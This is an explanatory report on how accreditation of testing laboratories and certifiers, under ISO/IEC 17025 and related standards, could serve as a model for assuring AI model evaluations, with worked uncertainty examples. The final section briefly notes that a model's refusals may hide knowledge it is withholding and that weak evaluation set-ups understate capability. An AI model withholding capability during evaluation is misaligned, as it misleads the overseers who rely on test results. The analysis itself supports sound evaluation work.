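# Accreditation of testing laboratories and of certification bodies as models for AI assurance

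## What is accreditation, and which standards does it use?

Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation which tests, inspects or certifies for others is competent and impartial in a specific kind of work. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can be accredited, and so can a firm that audits factories' quality procedures. An accreditation body grants this recognition. Most countries have one, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or Cofrac in France, but the United States has several, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Buyers and regulators rely on these bodies because they can rarely judge a laboratory's or an auditor's methods themselves.

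Two kinds of work by outside organisations have made accreditation relevant to artificial intelligence. The first measures what a model can do, and the organisations that do it are usually called external evaluators. One of them is METR, a Californian non-profit, which reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 could finish, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. The second checks how a company runs its AI activities. In January 2025 the developer Anthropic announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk processes and records by which it governs its development and use of AI. Schellman, which was accredited by ANAB, audited against ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for such systems.

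### From the company to the international agreement

The Anthropic certificate shows the chain of accreditation. Schellman, which examined Anthropic, is a conformity assessment body, a term that covers laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers. ANAB examined Schellman, and other accreditation bodies examine ANAB. According to ANAB's *International Recognition*, these peer assessments show that ANAB complies with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies.

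Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, mostly through six regional groups, and have no higher authority above them. The groups are themselves evaluated. European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* describes the European group's evaluation, which takes place every four years and is much like that of a single national body. Oversight at the highest level therefore comes from peers, who all have an interest in the system's good reputation.

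Until the end of 2025, two world associations ran the agreements between these peers. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration, medical testing and inspection. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification of management systems, products, processes and persons, as well as validation and verification. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both, as its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) announced. ILAC and IAF had agreed to merge in 2019, according to Global ACI's letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Both have stopped operating but still exist as legal entities, partly to protect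 their old trademarks. Not all their members moved at once. Global ACI began the year with 126 accreditation bodies as full members, and Germany's national body, DAkkS, joined only in September, as Global ACI (2026) reported.

Laboratories and certifiers still use the old ILAC and IAF marks on their documents. Global ACI designed a new mark, but its general assembly paused the introduction in April 2026. UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) explains that registration takes longer in some countries than in others, and that a staggered launch could confuse people and put some laboratories and certifiers at a competitive disadvantage. The pause was still in force in August, according to *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) from NATA, the Australian accreditation body. Global ACI expects the old marks to remain in use until January 2029 or later,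 so an ILAC or IAF mark on a new report does not mean that the accreditation has lapsed.

The members sign the Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, which Global ACI (2026) describes as an agreement between accreditation bodies to recognise each other's programmes and competence as equivalent. For example, according to *FAQ / Information* from HKAS, the Hong Kong accreditation service, its partners treat a report that carries HKAS's endorsement as having the same technical validity as one of their own. A manufacturer may then be able to test a product once and use the same report to sell it in many countries.

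European Accreditation's slogan, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!", overstates what this arrangement can deliver. The arrangement's signatories are accreditation bodies, not governments, so a government can still ask for more. For example, under the US Code of Federal Regulations as of 2024, an accreditation body seeking Food and Drug Administration recognition for its work with food-testing laboratories had to be an ILAC signatory for testing and meet the agency's additional requirements. A technically valid report also does not settle whether a product satisfies the importing country's law, which may set a different limit.

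### The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 17000

"Test", "audit" and "certify" each have a fixed meaning in this field, though everyday speech uses them almost interchangeably. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the reference for these terms. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object meets specified requirements. The object can be a product, a service, a management system, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that has been stated, in detail or in general terms.

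Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure. The definition doesn't require a pass mark, so a number alone is a complete test result. METR's figure for GPT-5 is a result of this kind, a measurement with no threshold for what makes a model acceptable.

Inspection goes further, because an inspector examines the object and decides whether it conforms, either to detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, to general ones. An engineer who sees the wear on a lift's cables and concludes that the lift is unsafe is inspecting it, even without using instruments.

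An audit is a process of gathering relevant information about an object and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. Audits of management systems are the most familiar kind, but ISO/IEC 17000 also allows audits of processes, products and services.

Validation and verification both rest on objective evidence, and both can apply to a claim. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, while verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true. For example, an assessor would validate an AI developer's claim that its safeguards will remain effective once a model is on sale, and verify its claim that it ran a certain set of safety tests before release. Laboratories also use the term "method validation" in a separate sense, to mean evidence that a test method is fit for the intended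 use of its results.

Someone must then review the findings from these activities, decide whether they show that the object meets the requirements, and issue a statement. ISO/IEC 17000 calls that last step attestation, and certification is attestation by a third party. A certificate is issued only if the requirements are met, so a company that fails a certification audit does not get one, whereas a test report can record unfavourable results. The assurance the statement gives is not in itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. The issuing body repeats its checks, which the standard calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the object no longer meets the requirements.

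A third party is independent of whoever provides the object being assessed and has no interest in it as a user. An external evaluator is therefore not always a third party, because a consultant who works on a developer's behalf and under its control counts as a first party, like the developer's own staff, even if the two companies are formally separate. The examples of second parties include regulators, since they represent the people who use the product. On that wording, a government institute that tested AI models to enforce a law would be a second party, and its verdict would not be a certification in the strict sense.

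### Accreditation, certification and licences

Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, but it always applies to a conformity assessment body. It attests that the body is competent and impartial and operates consistently "in performing specific conformity assessment activities", in the words of ISO/IEC. A company that advertises itself as "accredited to ISO/IEC 42001" is using the wrong word, because what it holds is a certificate from an accredited certifier.

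A licence, unlike accreditation, is permission from the state. Accreditation bodies may get their authority from government, but ISO/IEC 17000 also lists contracts and market acceptance as possible sources, and a finding of competence does not in itself permit or forbid anything. The European Union separates the two. Where EU product law requires a third-party check, only a notified body may carry it out, meaning a conformity assessment body that a national authority has designated. According to European Accreditation, accreditation is the preferred way for a candidate to prove its competence, but the national authority makes the designation.

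EU laws differ in how much they rely on accreditation. European Accreditation's *Directory of European legislations and EU schemes* (2025) records whether each law makes it mandatory or voluntary. The old directive on boiler efficiency sets minimum criteria for notified bodies without mentioning accreditation, while the 2024 regulation on ecodesign names it as the preferred proof of competence. Where EU law does not require accreditation, a national regulator can still make it compulsory.

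### One standard for each activity

The standard an accreditation body uses depends on the applicant's activity. Cofrac lists the standard it uses for each activity, and European Accreditation gives nearly the same list when it describes the eleven categories that the Global ACI arrangement covers. Seven of these standards are relevant to AI assurance. The table lists them along with ISO/IEC 17011, which governs the accreditation bodies.

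| Standard | Who holds the accreditation | What that body assesses | Document that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Characteristics of an item, by a set method | Test report or calibration certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Whether a product, process or service meets stated requirements | Product certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Whether an organisation's management system meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system certificate |
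| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Whether an object conforms, often by professional judgement | Inspection report or certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Whether a claim is plausible or true | Validation or verification statement |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | Whether a person has a defined competence | Personal certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Proficiency testing providers | How well laboratories perform, by comparing their results on the same item | Report on each laboratory's performance |
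| ISO/IEC 17011 | Nobody: accreditation bodies work to it and their peers evaluate them | Laboratories, certifiers and the other bodies above | Accreditation certificate with a scope |

The remaining categories of the arrangement cover medical laboratories, producers of reference materials and biobanks. None of the eleven categories is about AI, because they are defined by type of activity rather than subject matter. The new edition of ISO/IEC 17024, published in March 2026, does contain requirements on AI, but they concern certifiers' own use of it. According to Global ACI's (2026) summary, bodies that certify persons must check the output of any AI tools they use and keep a human in charge of it.

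### Scope

Accreditation covers only a defined scope, which is the list of tests, or types of certification, for which an accreditation body has found an organisation competent. A laboratory accredited to test for lead in water is not accredited to test for bacteria in milk until an assessor has looked at that work too. According to a presentation by the American accreditation body PJLA (2026), laboratories and certifiers may use the recognition mark only within their accredited scope, and never in a way that implies a product is certified.

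Accreditation bodies are themselves recognised only for particular standards. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (Global ACI, 2026) lists Lithuania's agency for testing, calibration and inspection from January 2018, and for the three kinds of certification from July 2019. It does not list the agency for ISO/IEC 17029. If a Lithuanian firm accredited by the agency verified an AI developer's claim, the recognition arrangement would not require accreditation bodies abroad to treat the firm's statement as equal to their own.

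For this reason, Global ACI advises regulators to require in their rules that accreditation be "for the relevant standard and scope". This probably matters more for AI than for older fields. A laboratory accredited for electrical safety testing could truthfully call itself accredited while running a language model test that no assessor had ever examined, and its accreditation would be no evidence of that test's quality.

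Certifiers of AI management systems, such as Schellman, come under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements specific to AI in 2025. The choice of standard for external evaluators such as METR is not settled. Measuring a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks looks like testing, which would fall under ISO/IEC 17025. But an evaluator may also give a professional opinion on whether a model is safe enough to release, or check a developer's account of its own safeguards, and those activities are closer to inspection or to validation and verification.

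The documents also serve different purposes. A test report gives results for one item, tested by one method, and does not cover what the developer does next. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records that the way a company governs AI met the standard at the time of the audit, and it contains no measurements of any model. These differences raise the questions of which standard should govern each kind of work and how much a buyer or regulator can safely conclude from the resulting document.

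## What does ISO/IEC 17025 require of a testing laboratory, and what does it guarantee?

ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what a laboratory must have and do so that others can rely on its results. It began in 1978 as a guide, which ISO turned into a full standard in 1999 and revised in 2005 and 2017, according to LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025*. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). The standard applies to laboratories of every size and in every field, whether they test items, calibrate instruments (compare their readings with known values) or take samples for later testing. It is therefore too broad to contain test methods or pass marks. The 2017 revision replaced some detailed instructions with performance requirements, which gives laboratories more freedom in how they work and probably leaves assessors with more to judge.

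Suppose a homeowner with old pipes sends a laboratory a bottle of tap water and asks whether it contains more lead than the legal limit, which in this example is 10 micrograms per litre (µg/L).

### Impartiality, staff and equipment

ISO/IEC 17025 makes each laboratory responsible for its own impartiality. The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality that arise from its ownership, finances, contracts and staff, and be able to show how it eliminates or reduces each one. It does not have to be independent. The drafters took their definition of impartiality from the standard for bodies that certify management systems, but deleted "independence" from the list of related terms. A manufacturer's own laboratory can therefore gain accreditation and test the manufacturer's products, if it can keep commercial pressure away from the results. Buyers who want a third-party laboratory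 have to ask for one separately.

The confidentiality rules mostly protect the customer. The laboratory must make legally binding commitments about the information it handles and tell the customer beforehand about anything it plans to publish. Accreditation does not require the laboratory to warn the public about a bad result. If a manufacturer pays for a test of its kettle and the kettle fails, the manufacturer can keep the report private unless a law or contract requires disclosure.

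The laboratory must document the education, training and experience required for each role that affects results. It must then authorise specific people for specific tasks, such as validating methods or releasing reports. Stating whether an item meets a limit needs its own authorisation, so a chemist may be allowed to measure lead in a water sample but not to declare that the sample passes.

Equipment includes software and reference materials as well as instruments. The laboratory checks each piece before first use and calibrates anything whose accuracy affects the result. These calibrations must be traceable, meaning that they are linked to a recognised reference by an unbroken chain of documented comparisons, each of which adds some uncertainty. To measure lead in water, for example, the laboratory might calibrate its spectrometer with a solution of certified lead content. The solution's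 supplier weighed the lead on a balance that a calibration laboratory had checked with masses traceable to the kilogram.

Some properties, such as the hardness of a metal, are defined by the procedure used to measure them and can't easily be traced to units like the kilogram. For these, the standard allows another reference, such as a clearly described method that people in the field agree is suitable, as long as the laboratory supports it with comparisons. An AI evaluator would probably have to rely on this alternative.

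### Methods, samples and records

The laboratory and the customer agree on the work before it starts. If the customer does not name a method, the laboratory chooses one and tells the customer which. The standard recommends published methods, such as those from standards organisations or scientific journals, but also allows a laboratory to develop its own.

A laboratory that uses a published method must verify it by showing that it can carry out the method properly and achieve the performance it needs. A laboratory that designs its own method, changes a published one or uses one outside its original purpose must go further and validate the method for the intended use. ISO/IEC give the example of a procedure ordinarily used to measure nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human blood serum. Serum contains proteins that could disturb the measurement, so good results on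 water would not be enough.

A laboratory can validate a method by, for example, measuring a material whose true value it already knows, varying conditions such as temperature to see whether the result shifts, or comparing the results with those of another validated method. The standard requires validation to be as extensive as the intended use demands, but does not set a minimum amount of evidence. The laboratory must keep a record of the results and a statement that the method is fit for that use. If it later changes the method in a way that affects the original validation, it must validate the method again.

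The laboratory must also label the bottle so that nobody can confuse it with another, protect it from contamination, and record anything wrong with it on arrival. If the bottle leaks, staff must ask the homeowner what to do. If the homeowner still wants the test, the laboratory must state in the report that the damage may have affected the result. Throughout the process, staff must record enough detail for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original.

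### Uncertainty and decision rules

Suppose the laboratory finds 9.5 µg/L. If it measured the same water again, it would probably get a slightly different number, and its calibration solution may be slightly off. The laboratory estimates the effect of each source of error as a standard uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation. If the scatter between repeats contributes 0.4 µg/L and the calibration solution 0.3 µg/L, and the two are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is u = √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 µg/L.

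Laboratories usually report the expanded uncertainty, U = k × u, where k is a coverage factor. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval with k = 2 covers about 95% of the values that the true concentration could reasonably have. Here U = 1.0 µg/L, so the result is 9.5 ± 1.0 µg/L. Where a test method does not allow a rigorous calculation, the standard accepts an estimate based on theory or on experience with the method.

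The limit of 10 falls inside that interval, so the laboratory needs a decision rule before it can say whether the water passes. The main guidance is ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), which Global ACI has since reissued in technically equivalent form (UKAS, 2026).

Under simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the measured value directly with the limit. The water passes because 9.5 is below 10, but there is about a 16% chance that the true concentration is above the limit. If the laboratory had measured almost exactly 10, that chance would have been close to 50%, which is why some people call this rule "shared risk".

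To apply a guard band, the laboratory subtracts a margin w from the limit and passes only items that measure below this lower threshold. If w = U, the threshold is 10 − 1.0 = 9.0 µg/L and the water fails. The table applies ILAC's examples of guard bands to the homeowner's case. The risks assume a single upper limit and normally distributed errors.

| Decision rule | Guard band w | Passes if the measured value is below | Chance that an item which passes is really over the limit |
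|---|---|---|---|
| Six sigma | 3U | 7.0 µg/L | Under 1 in a million |
| Three sigma | 1.5U | 8.5 µg/L | Under 0.16% |
| Guard band equal to U | U | 9.0 µg/L | Under 2.5% |
| ISO 14253-1, for machined parts | 0.83U | 9.17 µg/L | Under 5% |
| Simple acceptance | 0 | 10.0 µg/L | Under 50% |
| "Uncritical" | −U | 11.0 µg/L | Up to about 98% |

The last rule makes sense where a wrong rejection is the worse mistake, though it looks odd for drinking water. Under this rule, a rejected item has less than a 2.5% chance of actually being within the limit. ILAC cites a similar worked example in which police must be 99.9% certain that a driver broke the speed limit before issuing a ticket.

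With a guard band of U, a laboratory can report a "conditional pass" for values between 9.0 and 10.0 µg/L and a "conditional fail" for values between 10.0 and 11.0, as well as a plain pass or fail. The homeowner's water would get a conditional pass, which is more informative than either plain verdict.

If each laboratory bases the guard band on its own uncertainty, the verdict can depend on which laboratory does the test. A more precise laboratory with U = 0.4 would have a threshold of 9.6 µg/L and would pass the same water at the same reading of 9.5. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by basing its guard band on the largest uncertainty it allows, so an athlete faces the same limit at every laboratory. For meters that measure liquids such as petrol, the International Organization of Legal Metrology instead limits the test uncertainty itself to less than one-fifth of the maximum permissible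 error.

ILAC also distinguishes the risk for one particular item from the average risk across many. For example, a laboratory might check, with an uncertainty of U = 0.3 °C, whether a thermometer reads correctly to within 1.0 °C. One formula for keeping the average rate of wrong passes below 2% sets the acceptance limit at √(1.0² − 0.3²), or about 0.95 °C. A thermometer that only just passes still has a nearly 40% chance of being out of tolerance. The average is low because customers who manage a stock of instruments well rarely send in one that is near the limit. A customer with a single instrument and no records cannot assume that it is far from the limit.

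The customer and the laboratory must agree on the decision rule before the test, unless a law or the specification already fixes it. ILAC says that whoever receives the verdict bears the risk that it is wrong. A guard band that protects buyers from bad items also makes more good ones fail, so manufacturers have a reason to prefer simple acceptance. A reader who sees only "pass" should therefore find out which rule produced it.

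### Checks on the laboratory's own results

A laboratory can follow every step and still get consistently wrong results, for instance if its calibration solution has deteriorated. Staff can catch some of these errors internally by measuring reference materials, repeating old tests, or analysing samples whose contents they do not know. UKAS (2026) notes in a draft policy that external checks make a laboratory more likely to notice systematic errors, which internal work alone may miss.

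The usual external check is proficiency testing. A provider sends portions of the same material to several laboratories and compares their results with an assigned value. That value may come from a highly accurate reference measurement or from a consensus of the participants' results. Comparison with a consensus value will not reveal an error that most of the laboratories share.

The provider often converts each laboratory's result, x, into a z score:

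z = (x − X)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation the provider has chosen to represent how much competent laboratories' results should differ. By convention, a score is satisfactory if its absolute value is at most 2, questionable if it is between 2 and 3, and unsatisfactory if it is 3 or more. If the laboratory finds 7.0 µg/L of lead in a sample with an assigned value of 8.0 µg/L, and σ is 0.8 µg/L, then z = −1.25 and the result is satisfactory.

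The z score takes no account of the uncertainty that the laboratory claims. The En score, which is common in calibration, does:

En = (x − X)/√(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ is the laboratory's expanded uncertainty and U₂ is that of the assigned value. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. With U₁ = 1.0 and U₂ = 0.5, the laboratory scores about −0.89 and passes. If it had claimed an uncertainty of only 0.5, it would have scored about −1.41 and failed with the same measurement. The En score can therefore reveal overconfidence, but a laboratory could also pass by claiming a very large uncertainty. The z score helps guard against this, as does a customer who checks the claimed uncertainty.

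In new proficiency testing schemes, laboratories' results often agree poorly at first, according to *statistical method for proficiency* (2023), because the questions and reporting forms are new, the test items are artificial or the methods do not agree. Organisers may have to rank participants by percentile until agreement improves, which shows which laboratories differ from the rest but gives little indication of which are right.

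Many specialised tests have no comparison scheme, but laboratories can still be accredited for them. ILAC's international policy (2024) requires comparison with other laboratories when it is available, appropriate and necessary in light of the laboratory's risks. A scheme that covers only an important part of the activity may be adequate, and laboratories can also organise a small comparison among themselves. If none of this is possible, the laboratory must justify another approach, and the accreditation body must verify that the approach ensures valid results. The UKAS draft includes reference materials and repeated tests among the possible substitutes. I think these are weaker evidence for a method that only one laboratory uses, because nobody outside that laboratory has tried to reproduce its results.

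### Reports, mistakes and the management system

A second authorised person often reviews the result, and someone with authority must approve it before the laboratory releases it. The report identifies the customer, the item, the method and the dates, and includes a statement that the results relate only to the items tested. If the customer took the sample, the report must also make clear that the results apply to the sample as received. The laboratory must give the uncertainty when it matters to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it could affect whether the item meets a limit. For a pass or fail verdict, the report must identify the specification, the results the verdict covers and, unless the specification already contains it, the decision rule.

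Sometimes a laboratory discovers a mistake after it has sent out reports. If the lead solution turns out to be faulty, the standard requires the laboratory to decide how serious the problem is and check whether it affected earlier results. Where necessary, the laboratory must stop work, tell customers and recall its reports. The standard also requires a process for handling complaints.

The laboratory must support this work with a management system, for which the standard offers two options. Under option A, the laboratory follows the standard's own list of requirements, which covers documents, records, risks, improvement, corrective action, internal audits and management reviews. Under option B, it uses a system that meets ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, to support the rest of its work under ISO/IEC 17025. It must still meet all the technical requirements. An ISO 9001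 certificate alone shows that a laboratory manages its work in an orderly way, but not that its methods are valid.

### How an accreditation body assesses a laboratory

Procedures differ somewhat between countries, but the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) describes the usual steps. A laboratory applies with documents about its staff, equipment, methods and management system. The management system must have been running for at least two months before the assessment. The laboratory can ask for a preliminary visit to find problems early.

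The council then sends a team leader and technical assessors to the laboratory. It chooses assessors who know the particular kind of test, from government departments, universities, research organisations and industrial or commercial laboratories. The assessors interview key staff and the people who want authority to sign accredited reports. The laboratory also has to show that it can do the tests, by demonstrating them, analysing samples that the council supplies or joining a comparison with other laboratories. This practical check is the main difference from a review of paperwork, and it only works if the accreditation body can find assessors who understand the test.

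Assessors grade each problem they find, called a nonconformity, as critical, significant or minor. A critical nonconformity, such as a totally invalid test method or serious doubt about the laboratory's integrity, prevents accreditation for the test concerned. For the other two grades, the laboratory has a month to submit its corrective action, including a root-cause analysis. A committee that includes technical specialists reviews the assessors' report before the council grants accreditation.

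The Singapore Accreditation Council's certificate lasts four years and comes with a schedule of the tests it covers. Assessors normally return every twelve months and carry out a renewal assessment before the certificate expires. The council can also make unannounced visits, for instance after a complaint. If assessors find a critical problem at an accredited laboratory, the council may suspend or withdraw the accreditation. The laboratory has one week to submit a plan for correcting the problem. Once the assessors accept the plan, the laboratory must finish the corrections within a month of the assessment. The council can suspend accreditation for some tests and not others. A laboratory can also lose its accreditation temporarily because its authorised signatories have left.

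### Fixed and flexible scopes

Most schedules have a fixed scope, which names each test and its method. A laboratory must apply for an extension to add a test or switch to a substantially different method. In Singapore, a laboratory that wants the change considered at a routine visit must apply at least a month beforehand. A fixed scope is easy for customers to check, but it can be slow to update in a field where methods change every few months.

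A flexible scope allows a laboratory to change methods and other details on its own, within limits set by the accreditation body. For example, a laboratory accredited to measure metals in water by one type of spectrometry could add nickel to its list after validating the test, without waiting for an assessor. It could not add bacteria, which would require different skills and equipment. Before granting a flexible scope, the accreditation body has to examine how the laboratory develops, validates and approves new tests, as well as the tests themselves. The laboratory keeps an up-to-date list of what it offers, and assessors later check a selection of the changes.

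Either kind of scope can include a method that the laboratory developed itself, which the schedule often identifies by an internal document number. Anyone can buy a published standard, but a customer who wants to know exactly what an in-house test involved may have to ask the laboratory. The accreditation still means that assessors looked at the method's validation.

When a laboratory is accredited for many tests, assessors rarely watch all of them. ILAC expects accreditation bodies to ensure competence across the scope "to an adequate degree of confidence", which allows sampling. The strength of an accreditation therefore depends partly on how similar the tests assessors didn't watch are to those they did.

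### What an accredited report guarantees

If the lead test is within the laboratory's scope and the report carries the accreditation mark, the homeowner can rely on the fairly narrow claim that an outside body has found the laboratory competent for this test, and that the laboratory measured 9.5 ± 1.0 µg/L of lead in this bottle of water by the stated method. Accreditation makes a wrong result less likely but doesn't rule one out, and how often accredited laboratories fail in practice is a separate, empirical question.

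The report does not establish that the water is safe. The law sets the limit, and the laboratory only compares its measurement with that limit. The bottle might also contain arsenic or bacteria, which nobody asked the laboratory to test for.

The result also doesn't automatically apply to other water, even from the same tap. The homeowner filled one bottle on one day, and the laboratory had no control over how. Manufacturers face the same problem when they send in a carefully built prototype and then sell thousands of units from a production line. To extend the result to those units, someone has to choose a representative sample or keep checking production.

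A laboratory can also measure the wrong thing very accurately. Lead dissolves into water that stands in old pipes overnight. If a homeowner runs the tap for several minutes before filling the sample bottle, the result may be correct for that bottle but far below the lead level in the water the family drinks in the morning. Even excellent equipment, calculations and proficiency scores would not reveal the problem.

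Validation gives some protection against measuring the wrong quantity, because a method must be fit for its intended use. But that use can be defined too narrowly. A laboratory might validate its method for "lead in a water sample" when the homeowner wants to know how much lead the family is exposed to. With a published method, the laboratory may only have to verify that it can perform the test, and it can leave the choice of what to measure to the method's publisher or a regulator. Whoever commissions a test therefore still has to decide whether the reported quantity is the one that matters for their decision.

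## Can external AI model evaluations meet the requirements for laboratories?

Some external evaluations can meet the requirements for laboratories in ISO/IEC 17025. An evaluator that puts a fixed set of automatically graded questions to a fixed version of a model could probably satisfy most of them now, if it keeps good records and calculates the uncertainty of its results properly. Tests of AI agents, which work through many steps and use tools such as a command line, are further from meeting the standard, because evaluators often can't separate the model's ability from the quality of the test set-up. Validation is harder still, because there is little evidence so far on how well a score on a set of tasks predicts what a model would do, or help someone else do, outside the test.

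### Identifying the test item

To identify what was tested, an AI evaluator needs to record more than a water laboratory writes on a sample bottle, because a model's answers also depend on its instructions, its tools, the settings that control how random its output is, and any safeguards the developer has added. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It calls for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques, meaning the prompts, tools and other help evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance.

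In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) would add the permitted uses, the people who operate the system and whatever the evaluator left out. They say a finding applies only to the configuration the evaluator examined, so an updated model needs a new assessment. Reports under ISO/IEC 17025 are similarly limited to the items tested.

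Most of this is record-keeping that evaluators can do today. It is easiest with an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the file of numbers that makes up the model, and the evaluator can keep a copy and check that nobody has altered it. With a closed model, the evaluator usually sends questions to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer about which version answers them.

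If a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, it scores zero whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, and the evaluator may not know which. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around them. A laboratory would therefore have to treat the model with safeguards and the model without them as two different items.

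### Traceability without a reference standard

There is no kilogram of AI capability to which an evaluator could trace a score. The evaluator has to define the quantity by the procedure, as laboratories do for hardness. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, gives an equation that shows how much the procedure has to fix. In simplified form it is:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

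Y is the score, θ is the model's underlying ability, and ε is random error. The score also depends on the prompting or agent protocol p, the resources r the model may use, such as a maximum amount of text, and the judge or scoring procedure j. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Two laboratories should expect the same score only if they use the same benchmark version, p, r and j.

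Even a revision of the same test can change its scale. Costa compared results for seven models under two versions of METR's time-horizon test, which estimates the length of task that a model can finish half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new results to old ones had a slope of 1.206. A model with twice another's horizon under the old version would therefore typically have 2^1.206, or about 2.3, times the other's horizon under the new one. Anyone who combined the two sets of results into one series could mistake this change in scale for progress. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true change in scale may be slight.

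Hardness scales work because many laboratories use the same method and compare their results. This is less common in AI evaluation. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results in Costa's selected record, 52 came from METR's programme. Those measurements share tasks and procedures, so the same errors can affect many of them.

An open-weight model could serve as a reference material. Any laboratory could download the same file, run an agreed benchmark and compare its score with those of other laboratories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might supply another part of the system. In July 2026 it launched a programme with common data, metrics and scoring, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST keeps the datasets away from developers, which reduces the risk that models have already seen the test items in training, but it also means that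 other laboratories can't use those items to check their own set-ups.

Traceability therefore looks achievable for fixed benchmarks. It will take longer for agent tests because the protocol p includes a simulated environment that each laboratory would have to reproduce.

### Uncertainty: a worked example

The following example is invented. A regulator has decided that a model may complete at most 25% of a certain kind of hacking task. Evaluator A makes 200 runs and the model succeeds in 44 of them, a rate of 22%. If every run is independent, the standard uncertainty is:

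u = √(0.22 × 0.78/200) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

With a coverage factor of k = 2, the expanded uncertainty U is about 5.9 percentage points. The model passes under simple acceptance because its result of 22% is below the 25% threshold. With a guard band equal to U, the threshold falls to 19.1% and the model fails.

Evaluator B tests the same model on the same tasks but gives it better tools. The model succeeds in 62 of 200 runs, or 31%, with U of about 6.5 points. It now fails even by simple acceptance. The En score for the two results is:

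En = (31 − 22)/√(5.9² + 6.5²) ≈ 1.02

A score above 1 means that the two evaluators' results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Their arithmetic is correct, but their formula accounts only for random variation between independent runs, not for the choice of tasks or the quality of the tools.

Suppose that the 200 runs were really ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. Some tasks are easy for the model and others are almost impossible, so ten attempts at one task are worth less than attempts at ten different tasks. Suppose also that half of the variance in the results comes from differences between tasks and half from luck within each task. The total variance for A is 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716, so each half is 0.0858. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, the standard uncertainty becomes:

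u = √(0.0858/20 + 0.0858/200) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

For a claim about these 20 tasks and no others, the first term disappears. The table shows the results with k = 2.

| What the uncertainty covers | U for evaluator A | U for evaluator B | A's threshold with a guard band of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 runs, treated as independent | 5.9 points | 6.5 points | 19.1% |
| More attempts at these 20 tasks | 4.1 points | 4.6 points | 20.9% |
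| Other tasks of the same kind | 13.7 points | 15.3 points | 11.3% |

The regulator presumably cares about hacking in general, not just about hacking on these 20 tasks. If so, A's result is 22 ± 13.7%, which is almost useless for deciding whether the rate is below 25%. More attempts at the same tasks would barely help, because U would stay above 13 points even after a million attempts at each. The same number of runs, spread over 200 different tasks with one attempt at each, would reduce U to 5.9 points.

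The narrow uncertainty is the right one for comparing A with B, because they used the same tasks and any oddity in the task selection affected both. En then rises to about 1.45, which makes the disagreement harder to dismiss as chance.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's guide AI 800-3 for evaluators, centers on the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's summary of the guide, *New Report*, defines the first as performance on the questions in the test and the second as performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, the guide also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates how much scores vary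 between questions and how much they vary between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on problems about reading tables and on problems about spotting logical fallacies. On the table problems, their answers to any single question were more consistent, but their scores differed more from one question to the next. A laboratory would need to know this before deciding whether to run the test more times or write more questions. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

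Evaluators already have the mathematics to meet this part of ISO/IEC 17025. They have to state which accuracy they are estimating and stop counting repeated runs of the same task as new tasks.

Tools are a harder problem. Evaluator A could repeat the test for a year without discovering the nine points that B's tools added, because A would use the same weak set-up each time. Poor tools usually lower the score, and where the limit is a maximum, a low score is a pass, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to hire A.

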